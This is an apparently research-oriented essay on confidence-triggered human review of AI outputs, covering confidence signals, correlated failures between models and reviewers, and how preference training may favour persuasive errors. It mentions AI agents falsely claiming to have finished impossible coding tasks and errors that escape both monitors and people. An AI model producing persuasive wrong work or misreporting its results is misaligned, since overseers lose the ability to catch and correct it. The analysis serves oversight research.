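# Whether errors that escape a model's confidence signals also escape human reviewers

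## The question and the terms it needs

Confidence-triggered review divides work between an AI model and human experts. The model handles every case, and each result comes with a confidence signal, which is any measure of the model's certainty about its own output. An expert checks only the results with a low signal. Researchers have tried versions of this on cancer treatment records, online content moderation and fact-checking. It saves scarce expert time, but a wrong output with a high confidence score goes straight to the user.

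How serious that weakness is depends on what the expert would have done with those outputs, which the system never records. If the expert would have spotted the errors, more review or a better signal would remove them. But if the expert would have approved them anyway, more of the same review would achieve little, and reviewers' corrections would make the system look safer than it is.

### Why experts see only a fraction of the output

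Checking is slow even when the task is small. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, paid people to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot were factually accurate, with access to the web, and got about 25 ratings per hour. At that rate, one person would need about 76 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences once. Content moderation involves far more decisions. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, put the number of decisions to trust a model or call in a person at billions per day. In medicine the volumes are smaller, but the reviewers are clinicians, who may have to read a patient's whole treatment history to settle one question.

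The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how the trigger works:

1. An AI fact-checker searches the web and rates a sentence as accurate or inaccurate. This rating is the output.
2. The system runs the fact-checker 50 times, discards badly formatted runs and keeps the most common rating. The share of runs that agree with it is the confidence signal.
3. If the share is above a threshold of 0.62, the rating stands.
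4. If the share is 0.62 or lower, several people rate the sentence, and their majority verdict replaces the AI's.

The trigger sent 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, higher than the AI or the people achieved alone. (The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the gain.) Their percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors in all, of which only about 111 were in the flagged sentences. The other 125 or so, more than half, were unflagged errors, meaning wrong outputs that the signal did not send to review.

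The best threshold depends partly on the costs of errors and reviews. Bachar and colleagues assign one cost to an undetected error and another to a review, try a range of thresholds on held-out data, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, and their formula assumes that reviewers catch every error sent to them. That assumption matters because, at those costs, reviewing a wrong output is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 64% of the errors they see.

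### Four confidence signals

The simplest signal is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model to give a number from 0 to 100, or a word such as "medium", along with its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic, using its actual success rate on each type of problem as the target. Later models do it on request, through any commercial interface, but the quality varies. When ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models, five scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. The quality is improving. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that one model from June 2026 overstated its accuracy by 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6-sol,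 tested in July, was off by 0.1. Yet GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so a model can be right about its overall success rate and still give little sign of which answers are wrong.

Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes an answer one token at a time. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make 0.36. Long answers get very small products however good they are, so researchers often average the logarithms instead, which here corresponds to about 0.71 per token. The signal takes no extra computation because the model produces these numbers anyway, though many commercial interfaces withhold them. Lin and colleagues point out that it measures uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about the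 claim. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", each version gets a low probability even though all three give the same answer.

A third approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with an answer it had produced earlier, and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. Their confidence signal, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Because the model chooses only a letter, this probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were too close to 50% to be useful. Adding examples helped, and so did showing the model several of its other attempts, at least for short answers. Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers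 from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, perhaps because a model tends to find its own mistakes plausible.

Agreement across samples means asking the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, and counting how often it gives the most common answer. For free text, someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers, group those that logically imply one another, and compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In the simpler version of the method this is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Ten answers that all mean Paris give 0, eight for Paris and two for Lyon give 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. Each sample requires a full extra run of the model. Farquhar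 and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that returns with the same meaning in every sample a self-consistent error. Agreement necessarily scores such an answer as fully confident.

### Comparing signals, and the training that disturbs them

The usual measure of a confidence signal is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones with 0.80 and 0.50. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong answer has the lower confidence in five (the exception is 0.80 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.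 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. It therefore differs from calibration, which is about whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open models on mathematics questions. Stated confidence from a single run had an average AUROC of 0.71. With two runs, averaging stated confidence with agreement between the runs raised that to 0.84.

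A confidence signal with a respectable AUROC can still miss many errors. In the small example above, a threshold of 0.70 sends one wrong answer and one correct answer to review but misses the wrong answer at 0.80. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested small open models on questions about company filings, where P(True) had an AUROC of roughly 0.7. If reviewers could check a fifth of one model's answers, using P(True) to choose them caught 37% of the errors, while choosing at random would have caught 20%.

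Preference training matters for both confidence signals and human review. People compare or rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and they then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jain and colleagues describe the worry that, where people cannot judge an output properly, this training may reward whatever looks good to them. RLHF can also disrupt the confidence signals. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model's token probabilities were badly calibrated, although a single adjustment that flattened all the probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for models trained this way, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities,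 often with half the calibration error.

### Sorting the errors

The table sorts each of a system's wrong outputs by whether the confidence signal sent it to review and whether a human reviewer catches it, or would if shown it. A wrong output that a reviewer approves, or would approve, is a human miss. Each letter in the table stands for a number of errors.

| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer approves it |
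|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *a*: review works | *b*: human miss despite review |
| **Unflagged** | *c*: a reviewer would catch it, but nobody looks | *d*: shared miss |

The human false positive rate, meaning the share of all wrong outputs that reviewers judge to be correct, is (*b* + *d*) divided by the total. The coincidence claim is that the human miss rate is higher among unflagged errors than among flagged ones:

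*d* / (*c* + *d*) > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two sides are equal, knowing that the signal missed an error doesn't help predict whether a person would miss it too. If the inequality runs the other way, people spot unflagged errors more easily than flagged ones, and the trigger sends reviewers the mistakes they are worse at seeing. All of this depends on the threshold, since raising it moves errors from the bottom row to the top.

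The rows, which record the model's confidence, are easy to fill in. Wang counts an answer as confident when eight repeat samples all match it. By that standard, 19% of one model's answers were confident and wrong, and 11% were unsure and wrong. For another model, the figures were 5% and 35%. The columns are harder to fill in because they require human verdicts. Wang writes that confidently wrong answers "pass both automated filters and the human reader's own judgment", the strongest form of the coincidence claim, but Wang's grid records only confidence and correctness.

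### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about shared misses tend to conflate three claims: that such errors exist, that they are more common than expected by chance, and that they are the ones that cause the harm.

The existence claim, that *d* is above zero, needs only one documented case in which a model was confident, a competent reviewer approved the output, and later evidence proved it wrong. Some overlap is almost inevitable because both the signals and the reviewers are imperfect, so a striking anecdote shouldn't change anyone's view much.

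Measuring coincidence requires a set of errors with the confidence signal recorded for each, and human verdicts on both flagged and unflagged errors. Ordinary review logs cannot supply this, because nobody reviewed the unflagged outputs. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, which De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe as past decisions hiding the true outcome of some cases. For example, a court that detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A strict confidence threshold violates that assumption. The practical remedy is to send reviewers a random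 sample of the confident outputs as well. Jain and colleagues did something close to this when they had people rate all 1,918 sentences, including those on which the AI was confident.

Answering the question also requires a source of truth other than the reviewer. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) simulated review of 136 cancer patients' records, where a model had to work out which successive course of treatment each patient was on. Clinicians had to review 62% of patients in order of the model's stated confidence, or 82% in random order, to bring the share of patients with an undetected error down to 5%. This is good evidence that the signal saves work, but the simulation treats the clinician's answer as correct, so the right-hand column of the table is necessarily empty. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or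 Escalate*, also take human judgment as the standard. They use confidence to guarantee a chosen level of agreement between an AI judge and human judges, and agreement counts even when the humans are wrong.

The harm an error does must be measured separately from whether anyone noticed it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the number of missed errors and the harm they do can diverge. The study used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unread. Two rankings came close to that minimum. One used only the estimated chance of error, while the other also weighed how severe an error was and how easily a reviewer could repair it. The second selected about 102 repairable errors for review, against 43 for the first, but left more severity-weighted error behind because many of the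 severe errors were hard to repair. The researchers made the errors themselves and assigned severity by type, so the result is a caution about measurement and doesn't establish whether errors missed by both confidence signals and reviewers do serious harm in practice.

### Making an error and failing to notice one

A human miss occurs when a reviewer checks an answer and fails to notice an error in it, which is different from getting the answer wrong oneself. A reviewer may notice a gap in a proof they could never have written, or overlook a wrong total in a sum they would have done correctly. A test in which people and models answer the same questions therefore measures whether they make the same errors, which is at best indirect evidence of what a reviewer would miss.

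Jain and colleagues have data on how much the difference can matter. On flagged sentences that the AI had rated wrongly, people working without help gave the right rating 61.5% of the time. People who also saw the AI's mistaken verdict, with its evidence and reasoning, did significantly worse. Those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 64.0% of the time, no worse than people without help. So for these sentences, a test of unaided judgment would understate how often reviewers go wrong when they see the AI's verdict and reasoning. However, the sentences all came from the low-confidence set, and a mistaken verdict could affect people more or less where the AI was confident.

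## Reasons to expect shared misses, and reasons not to

Engineers faced a similar question long before language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Writing a program several times was expensive, so interest came mostly from builders of safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models have made code cheaper to produce.

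The figure of three in a million holds only if the failures are unrelated. A confidence signal and a human reviewer are also two checks on the same output, so it matters here too whether a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely.

### Programs that failed together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been run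 on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, whereas unrelated failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching doesn't explain the excess, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities.

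About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these tended to be more obscure than the rest. A typical slip by a single programmer was a wrong array index. The shared faults were more like gaps in understanding. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips but miss shared misconceptions.

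Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that later experiments gave similar results. They also point out that, in Knight and Leveson's data, taking the majority answer of three programs was on average ten times as reliable as using one. The improvement was large, though smaller than the theory predicted.

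### A formula for failing together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a reason to expect joint failures even from programmers who never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. If two people write their programs separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

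P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that half of the inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 50%. The average failure rate is 30%, so if failures were unrelated, two programs would both fail on 9% of inputs. But they both fail on 1% of the easy inputs and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 13%. The extra four percentage points are the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are unrelated only if the failure rate θ is the same for practically every input, which hardly ever happens.

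When failures are rare, two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 58 inputs in 10,000 and a pair fails together on 37. Multiplying the individual rates would predict a joint failure on only about one input in 30,000.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the reasoning with two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, one set of conditions in ten stops every such pump and the other nine stop none, so a second pump adds no protection.

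All of this assumes two checks of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose method B fails on 50% of the inputs that are easy for A and on 10% of those that are hard for A. Each method still fails 30% of the time, but they now fail together on only 5% of inputs, less often than if their failures were unrelated. The formula therefore allows two checks to have different weak points, though Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify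 assuming a negative covariance for real software.

### Applying it to a signal and a reviewer

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the model to how errors are found instead of how they are made, which is much closer to confidence-triggered review. For a given error, let *s* be the chance that the confidence signal fails to flag it, and *h* the chance that a reviewer would approve it. The proportion of errors that are shared misses is then the mean of *s* times the mean of *h*, plus their covariance. The coincidence claim, that reviewers miss a larger share of the unflagged errors than of the flagged ones, means that this covariance is positive.

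Going from one error to the average assumes that, for any particular error, a failure of the signal does not affect the reviewer. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same formula for a doctor who reads X-rays with a computer's help, and were unsure that the assumption holds once the doctor has seen the computer's marks. A reviewer who sees "98% confident" beside an answer is in a similar position. If the number makes the reviewer less careful, it creates shared misses even where the model and the reviewer have different weak points.

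The formula also averages over errors only, not over all outputs. Among errors, difficulty that lowers the model's confidence and also leads the reviewer to miss errors makes the covariance negative. When a question is hard for the model, its confidence will often be low, so the signal will flag the error. If the question is hard for the reviewer too, the reviewer will miss an error that the signal flagged. Meanwhile, a confident error on an easy question may be obvious to any competent reader. This weakens the common argument that the model and the reviewer will fail together because hard questions are hard for everyone.

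The covariance is positive only if something makes a wrong answer look right to both the model and the reviewer. It could be a popular misconception, a case that hardly anyone thinks of, or a misleading document they both rely on. For example, a programmer who forgot the 180-degree angle had no particular reason to doubt the code, and neither did a reviewer who forgot it too.

In an experiment, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues measured the covariance for two ways of finding faults. They used data from computer science students who had learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. The students worked on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted errors taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

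| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate, checkers | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average miss rate, testers | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Expected to escape one of each, if misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Expected to escape one of each, using the rates for each fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Covariance | +0.004 | −0.038 |

In the second program, each method tended to catch faults that the other missed. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of checkers missed, while 81% of checkers missed another that only 28% of testers missed. In the first program, the two methods' misses were almost unrelated. The same people using the same methods got different results on different sets of errors, which is a good reason not to assume that a covariance measured on one kind of work holds for another. With only eight faults in each program, though, a few unusual ones could account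 for the difference.

Even in the first program, adding a different method was better than repeating one. The model predicts that 23.5% of the program's faults would escape two checkers and 28.2% would escape two testers, against 19.9% for one of each. These predictions are based on individual miss rates, since no checker and tester worked as a pair. Both methods also relied on people, whereas a confidence signal works quite differently from a reader, which gives some hope of a low or negative covariance. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up human misconceptions from it.

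### What the overlap changes

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. The confidence signal fails to flag 40 of them, and reviewers would approve 30 of the 100 if they saw them all. Given only these totals, the number of shared misses could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

| | Unrelated | Strong coincidence | Opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misses | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| Flagged errors that reviewers catch | 42 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
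| Errors left after triggered review | 58 | 43 | 67 |
| Unflagged errors that a human audit would find | 28 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Errors left after reviewing everything | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, reviewers would approve 30% of the 40 unflagged errors if they checked them, which makes 12 shared misses. They would also approve 18 of the flagged errors. So 58 errors survive triggered review, including the 40 that nobody checked and the 18 that a reviewer approved.

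With strong coincidence, 27 of the 30 human misses are unflagged. Reviewers then miss only three flagged errors, and the number of errors that survive falls from 58 in the unrelated case to 43. The number falls, even though coincidence is supposed to be the bad case, because the trigger saves effort by skipping the unflagged outputs, and reviewers would have approved most of the errors there anyway. Reviewing everything leaves 30 errors however the misses overlap, so using the trigger lets through 28 extra errors in the unrelated case and 13 under strong coincidence.

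Coincidence does make the remaining errors harder to see. Suppose the operator has people check all the unflagged outputs. They find 28 of the 40 errors in the unrelated case, but only 13 under strong coincidence. An operator who takes 13 as the total will think the unflagged outputs contain about a third as many errors as they do. Routine reviews are just as misleading, because reviewers catch 95% of the flagged errors but would catch only a third of the unflagged ones. Planting errors among the flagged outputs wouldn't reveal the problem either if the planted errors resembled the ones already there.

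If reviewers' misses are unrelated to those of the model's confidence signals, or if reviewers tend to catch what the signals miss, more review by the same people helps a lot. But if both mostly miss the same errors, more review soon stops helping, and the operator needs a check with different weak points, such as running the code, repeating the measurement, or asking someone from another field.

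### Selection by approval

So far we have taken a model's errors as given, but preference training changes which errors it makes. People approve of some wrong outputs, so the errors that remain after training may be the ones that look best to them.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* looks at how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable while making the versions more alike. Littlewood also raised the possibility that work on the reliability of individual components might leave most of their common faults in place, but found little hard evidence either way.

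A hypothetical set of 100 wrong answers can show the effect of selection. Twenty are persuasive, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of missing each one. The other 80 are plainly wrong, and a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each one. Before any selection, reviewers would miss on average 18 of the persuasive answers and 16 of the plainly wrong ones, or 34% overall.

Now suppose that training keeps errors in proportion to how often people approve them and replaces the rest with correct answers. That leaves 34 errors, 18 persuasive and 16 plain. Reviewers would miss about 16 of the persuasive errors and 3 of the plain ones. The miss rate would rise from 34% to about 57%, because persuasive errors would now be more than half of the errors, but the number of misses would fall from 34 to about 19.

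This kind of training acts as a first round of review, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies. If reviewers missed all errors equally often, two rounds would let through 34% of 34%, or about 12 errors in 100. Because reviewers miss persuasive and plain errors at different rates, about 8 more get through. Selection by approval is therefore less effective than it seems, but it still removes errors of both kinds.

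Total misses go up only if training also creates new persuasive errors. In this example, it would take about 16 new ones to bring misses back to 34. They could arise because the model learns to make weak work look finished, or because it can't produce a correct answer and has to replace a rejected one with something else. If all 66 replacements were wrong answers with the same mix as the survivors, reviewers would miss 57 of the 100, up from 34 before training. So a higher human false positive rate after training doesn't by itself show that more errors get past people. That also depends on how many wrong answers there were before and after, which can be checked in an RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues.

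### Does selection also raise confidence?

An error that fools people is a shared miss only if the confidence signal also fails to flag it. When the signal is agreement across samples, the same kind of selection can cause it to miss the error too. For example, a model might never answer a certain question correctly, giving one persuasive wrong answer in 30% of samples and various plainly wrong answers in the other 70%. Agreement is then low enough that the trigger sends the answer to a person.

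Suppose that training multiplies the frequency of each answer by its approval rate, using the same 90% and 20% as before. After one round, the persuasive answer makes up 66% of samples. That is above the 62% threshold in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system, so nobody would review it. After a second round it makes up 90%, so training has made the model confident in a persuasive error it was previously uncertain about.

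The result is different if the model sometimes finds the correct answer and people approve it just as readily. Suppose the correct answer and the persuasive wrong one each start at 30%, and the other 40% of answers are plainly wrong. After two rounds, each of the two leading answers has about 48%. Selecting for approval has removed most of the plainly wrong answers but hasn't favored either leading answer, so the disagreement between them still triggers a review. In this simplified example, selection produces confident shared misses mainly where the model has no correct answer to compete with the persuasive one. Real training adjusts the whole model at once, not each question separately, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

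For preference training to make a model's misses coincide with reviewers' misses, it has to raise the model's confidence in persuasive errors more than in other errors. If it raised confidence in every answer by a similar amount, a developer could compensate by raising the threshold. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration with a single adjustment. Evidence of poor calibration after preference training doesn't show whether confidence rose more for persuasive errors, because it doesn't distinguish errors that people would notice from errors they wouldn't.

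### The argument from automated alignment research

The most developed case for expecting people to miss AI errors comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on keeping future AI systems safe. The agents' work feeds into an overall estimate of how likely the next system is to be covertly pursuing its own goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

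They consider tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model says about a much more powerful one. In most fields, people discover such mistakes when later work fails. Here, the first clear sign could be the release of a dangerous system. They give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to notice than errors in human research, but they don't discuss confidence signals, which leaves open how each reason bears on shared misses.

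Their first reason is optimisation pressure. Because training rewards research that looks correct, the errors that remain should be "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". The example of the 100 wrong answers supports this claim about the proportion of remaining errors that are hard to catch. It doesn't support the further suggestion that reviewed AI research might contain more errors than comparable human research, unless training also produces new persuasive errors or agents start out with more errors. Optimisation pressure can also raise the model's confidence, as described above, so it is a plausible source of shared misses.

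Another reason to expect shared misses is that agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would. An agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. The name takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer may not think to look at it. The agent would have no reason to be unsure about it either, so this could well be a shared miss. But this argument is in tension with the argument from shared misconceptions, in which errors escape because people and models think alike rather than differently. Strange mistakes can also be very easy to spot. Whether an unfamiliar error is easier or harder to notice than a familiar one probably depends on whether it appears where reviewers normally look.

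Correlation between outputs has the most direct effect on confidence. Copies of one model share their weights and training, so an error in one is likely to appear in the others. Agreement across samples then rises without the answer becoming more reliable, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues describe. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with combining evidence, since ten papers by AI agents may each seem to support a system's safety while all relying on the same doubtful theory of how AI systems behave. Correlation alone doesn't imply that people will miss the error, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases too, so a second reviewer may add less than expected.

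Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that layered safeguards can protect far less when their failures are correlated. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases. Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. After comparing seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many but not all of their weaknesses.

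Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to produce far more research than people can read carefully. Rushed reviewers will miss more errors, both flagged and unflagged, so volume is no reason to expect them to be especially likely to miss the unflagged ones. But volume makes it more attractive to review only the work that sets off a trigger, which leaves more work unchecked.

Finally, some arguments may be beyond human understanding, perhaps because they use concepts that people don't have. Bowkis and colleagues say that errors in such arguments would be impossible to identify. Reviewers would miss these errors only if they approved work they couldn't follow, but refusing all such work would also throw away good work. There is also no particular reason to think the model would be confident in these arguments. It may be unsure about work at the limit of its abilities, and its errors would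 then be flagged. If reviewers approved them anyway, the misses would not be shared, because the model's confidence signals would have caught the errors.

Of the five reasons, correlated outputs most clearly predict high confidence in errors, optimisation pressure does so under certain conditions, and unfamiliar mistakes might. Volume and incomprehensible arguments predict that humans will miss errors, but not whether the confidence signal will flag them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors on complex research are still fairly easy to catch. They also cite failures on hard tasks, including false claims to have completed impossible coding tasks. These failures show that models make errors that could become shared misses, but not how often a confidence signal and a competent reviewer would both let them through.

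### Errors that a model registers and people miss

Preference training works on what a model writes, and it may leave information about whether an answer is true elsewhere in the model's computations, where people's approval has little effect. A confidence signal that used this information could be low for exactly the errors that training had made persuasive. The covariance would then be negative, the opposite of what the argument from selection predicts.

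Whether a confidence signal can catch an error that reviewers miss depends on why the answer is wrong. If the model absorbed a popular misconception from its training data, it has nothing that conflicts with its wrong answer, and its confidence will probably be high. But suppose the model could have produced the right answer, and training favoured a wrong one because reviewers preferred it. To produce answers like that reliably, the model may need to keep track of both what is true and what people like to hear. A good confidence signal would detect the difference between them.

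Stated confidence is poorly suited to flagging errors that reviewers miss. It is part of the output, so the training that made an answer persuasive may also have rewarded a confident tone. P(True), a model's verdict on its own answer, is a little further removed from the answer because it comes from a separate question, but Wang's tests of it recorded no human verdicts. To find out whether a confidence signal can flag errors that people miss, researchers would need to compare its values on wrong answers that fooled reviewers with its values on wrong answers that didn't.

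### How often people are wrong, and about what

Designing an oversight system requires some assumption about human error. Research on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, assumes that people may be wrong on some small fraction of questions, usually written ε (epsilon), without anyone needing to know which ones. This is weaker than assuming that people are always right, which is clearly too strong.

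A debate can allow for this by letting the AI that attacks a claim replace the human judge's answers with its own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If the AI defending the claim can still win, its argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments that might be wrong. This result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is less clear whether it holds when their computing power is limited.

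The difficulty is that ε is a fraction of ordinary questions, while a trained debater chooses which questions to ask. Suppose that people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, or 100 in 10,000. The debater learns which questions help it win, and might end up asking mainly from a set of 200 that includes all 100 mistakes. The judge would then be wrong about half the time, even though the error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

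The same thing happens in the example with 100 errors. Reviewers miss 30% of the errors overall, but under strong coincidence they miss 5% of the flagged errors and 67.5% of the unflagged ones. Because the trigger changes which errors reviewers see, the overall miss rate is a poor guide to the errors that reach users, and a miss rate measured on the flagged outputs is even less useful.

One objection is that this assumption may demand too much of the honest side. For example, two AI systems might debate whether a particular computer program will eventually stop, before a judge who can always answer such questions. Only a tiny fraction of the judge's possible answers bear on this program, so the attacking side could replace all of them and stay within its allowance. The defending side would then need its own proof, without help from the judge's knowledge.

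Another, more practical objection is that measuring how often people are wrong requires the right answers, and such methods exist because nobody has those answers for many important questions. For some questions, though, more effort gives better answers. A team of experts with plenty of time can serve as the standard for a single reviewer in a hurry, provided that the researchers know which questions the system will ask. Where that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The allowance would depend on how cautious the system can be while still making useful progress, without any evidence about how often people are wrong.

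Applying the expert-team approach to confidence-triggered review would mean giving a random sample of the confident outputs to both the usual reviewer and a much better-resourced team, then counting the errors that only the team finds. Errors that both miss because they share a misconception would still go uncounted.

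## Confident wrong answers, and whether people make the same ones

Researchers have closely studied how confidence signals fail, mostly using short factual questions and without human reviewers. Their data on people mainly covers which questions people get wrong when they answer themselves.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

To find self-consistent errors, which agreement across samples can't flag, Tan and colleagues compared each model's main answer, generated without randomness, with a reference answer. Whenever the main answer was wrong, they generated 15 more with some randomness. They classified the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the main answer, and as inconsistent if any differed. An error can pass this test even if the model sometimes answers differently, since a model that gives a wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a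 row.

Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So a larger model makes fewer mistakes, but disagreement between its samples exposes a smaller share of them.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across both sets of questions and four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

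| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Part of the result for semantic entropy follows from the definition. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. A self-consistent error can therefore tie with a correct answer but never look more suspect, which caps the AUROC at 0.5. Correct answers that vary between samples pull it lower still. (The few values slightly above 0.5 probably arise because semantic entropy used ten samples, not the 15 that defined the errors.)

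The drop for P(True) is more informative, because P(True) doesn't depend on agreement between samples. It was still somewhat useful on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75, but on science questions its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.66. Asking a model to check an answer it gives every time helps only a little.

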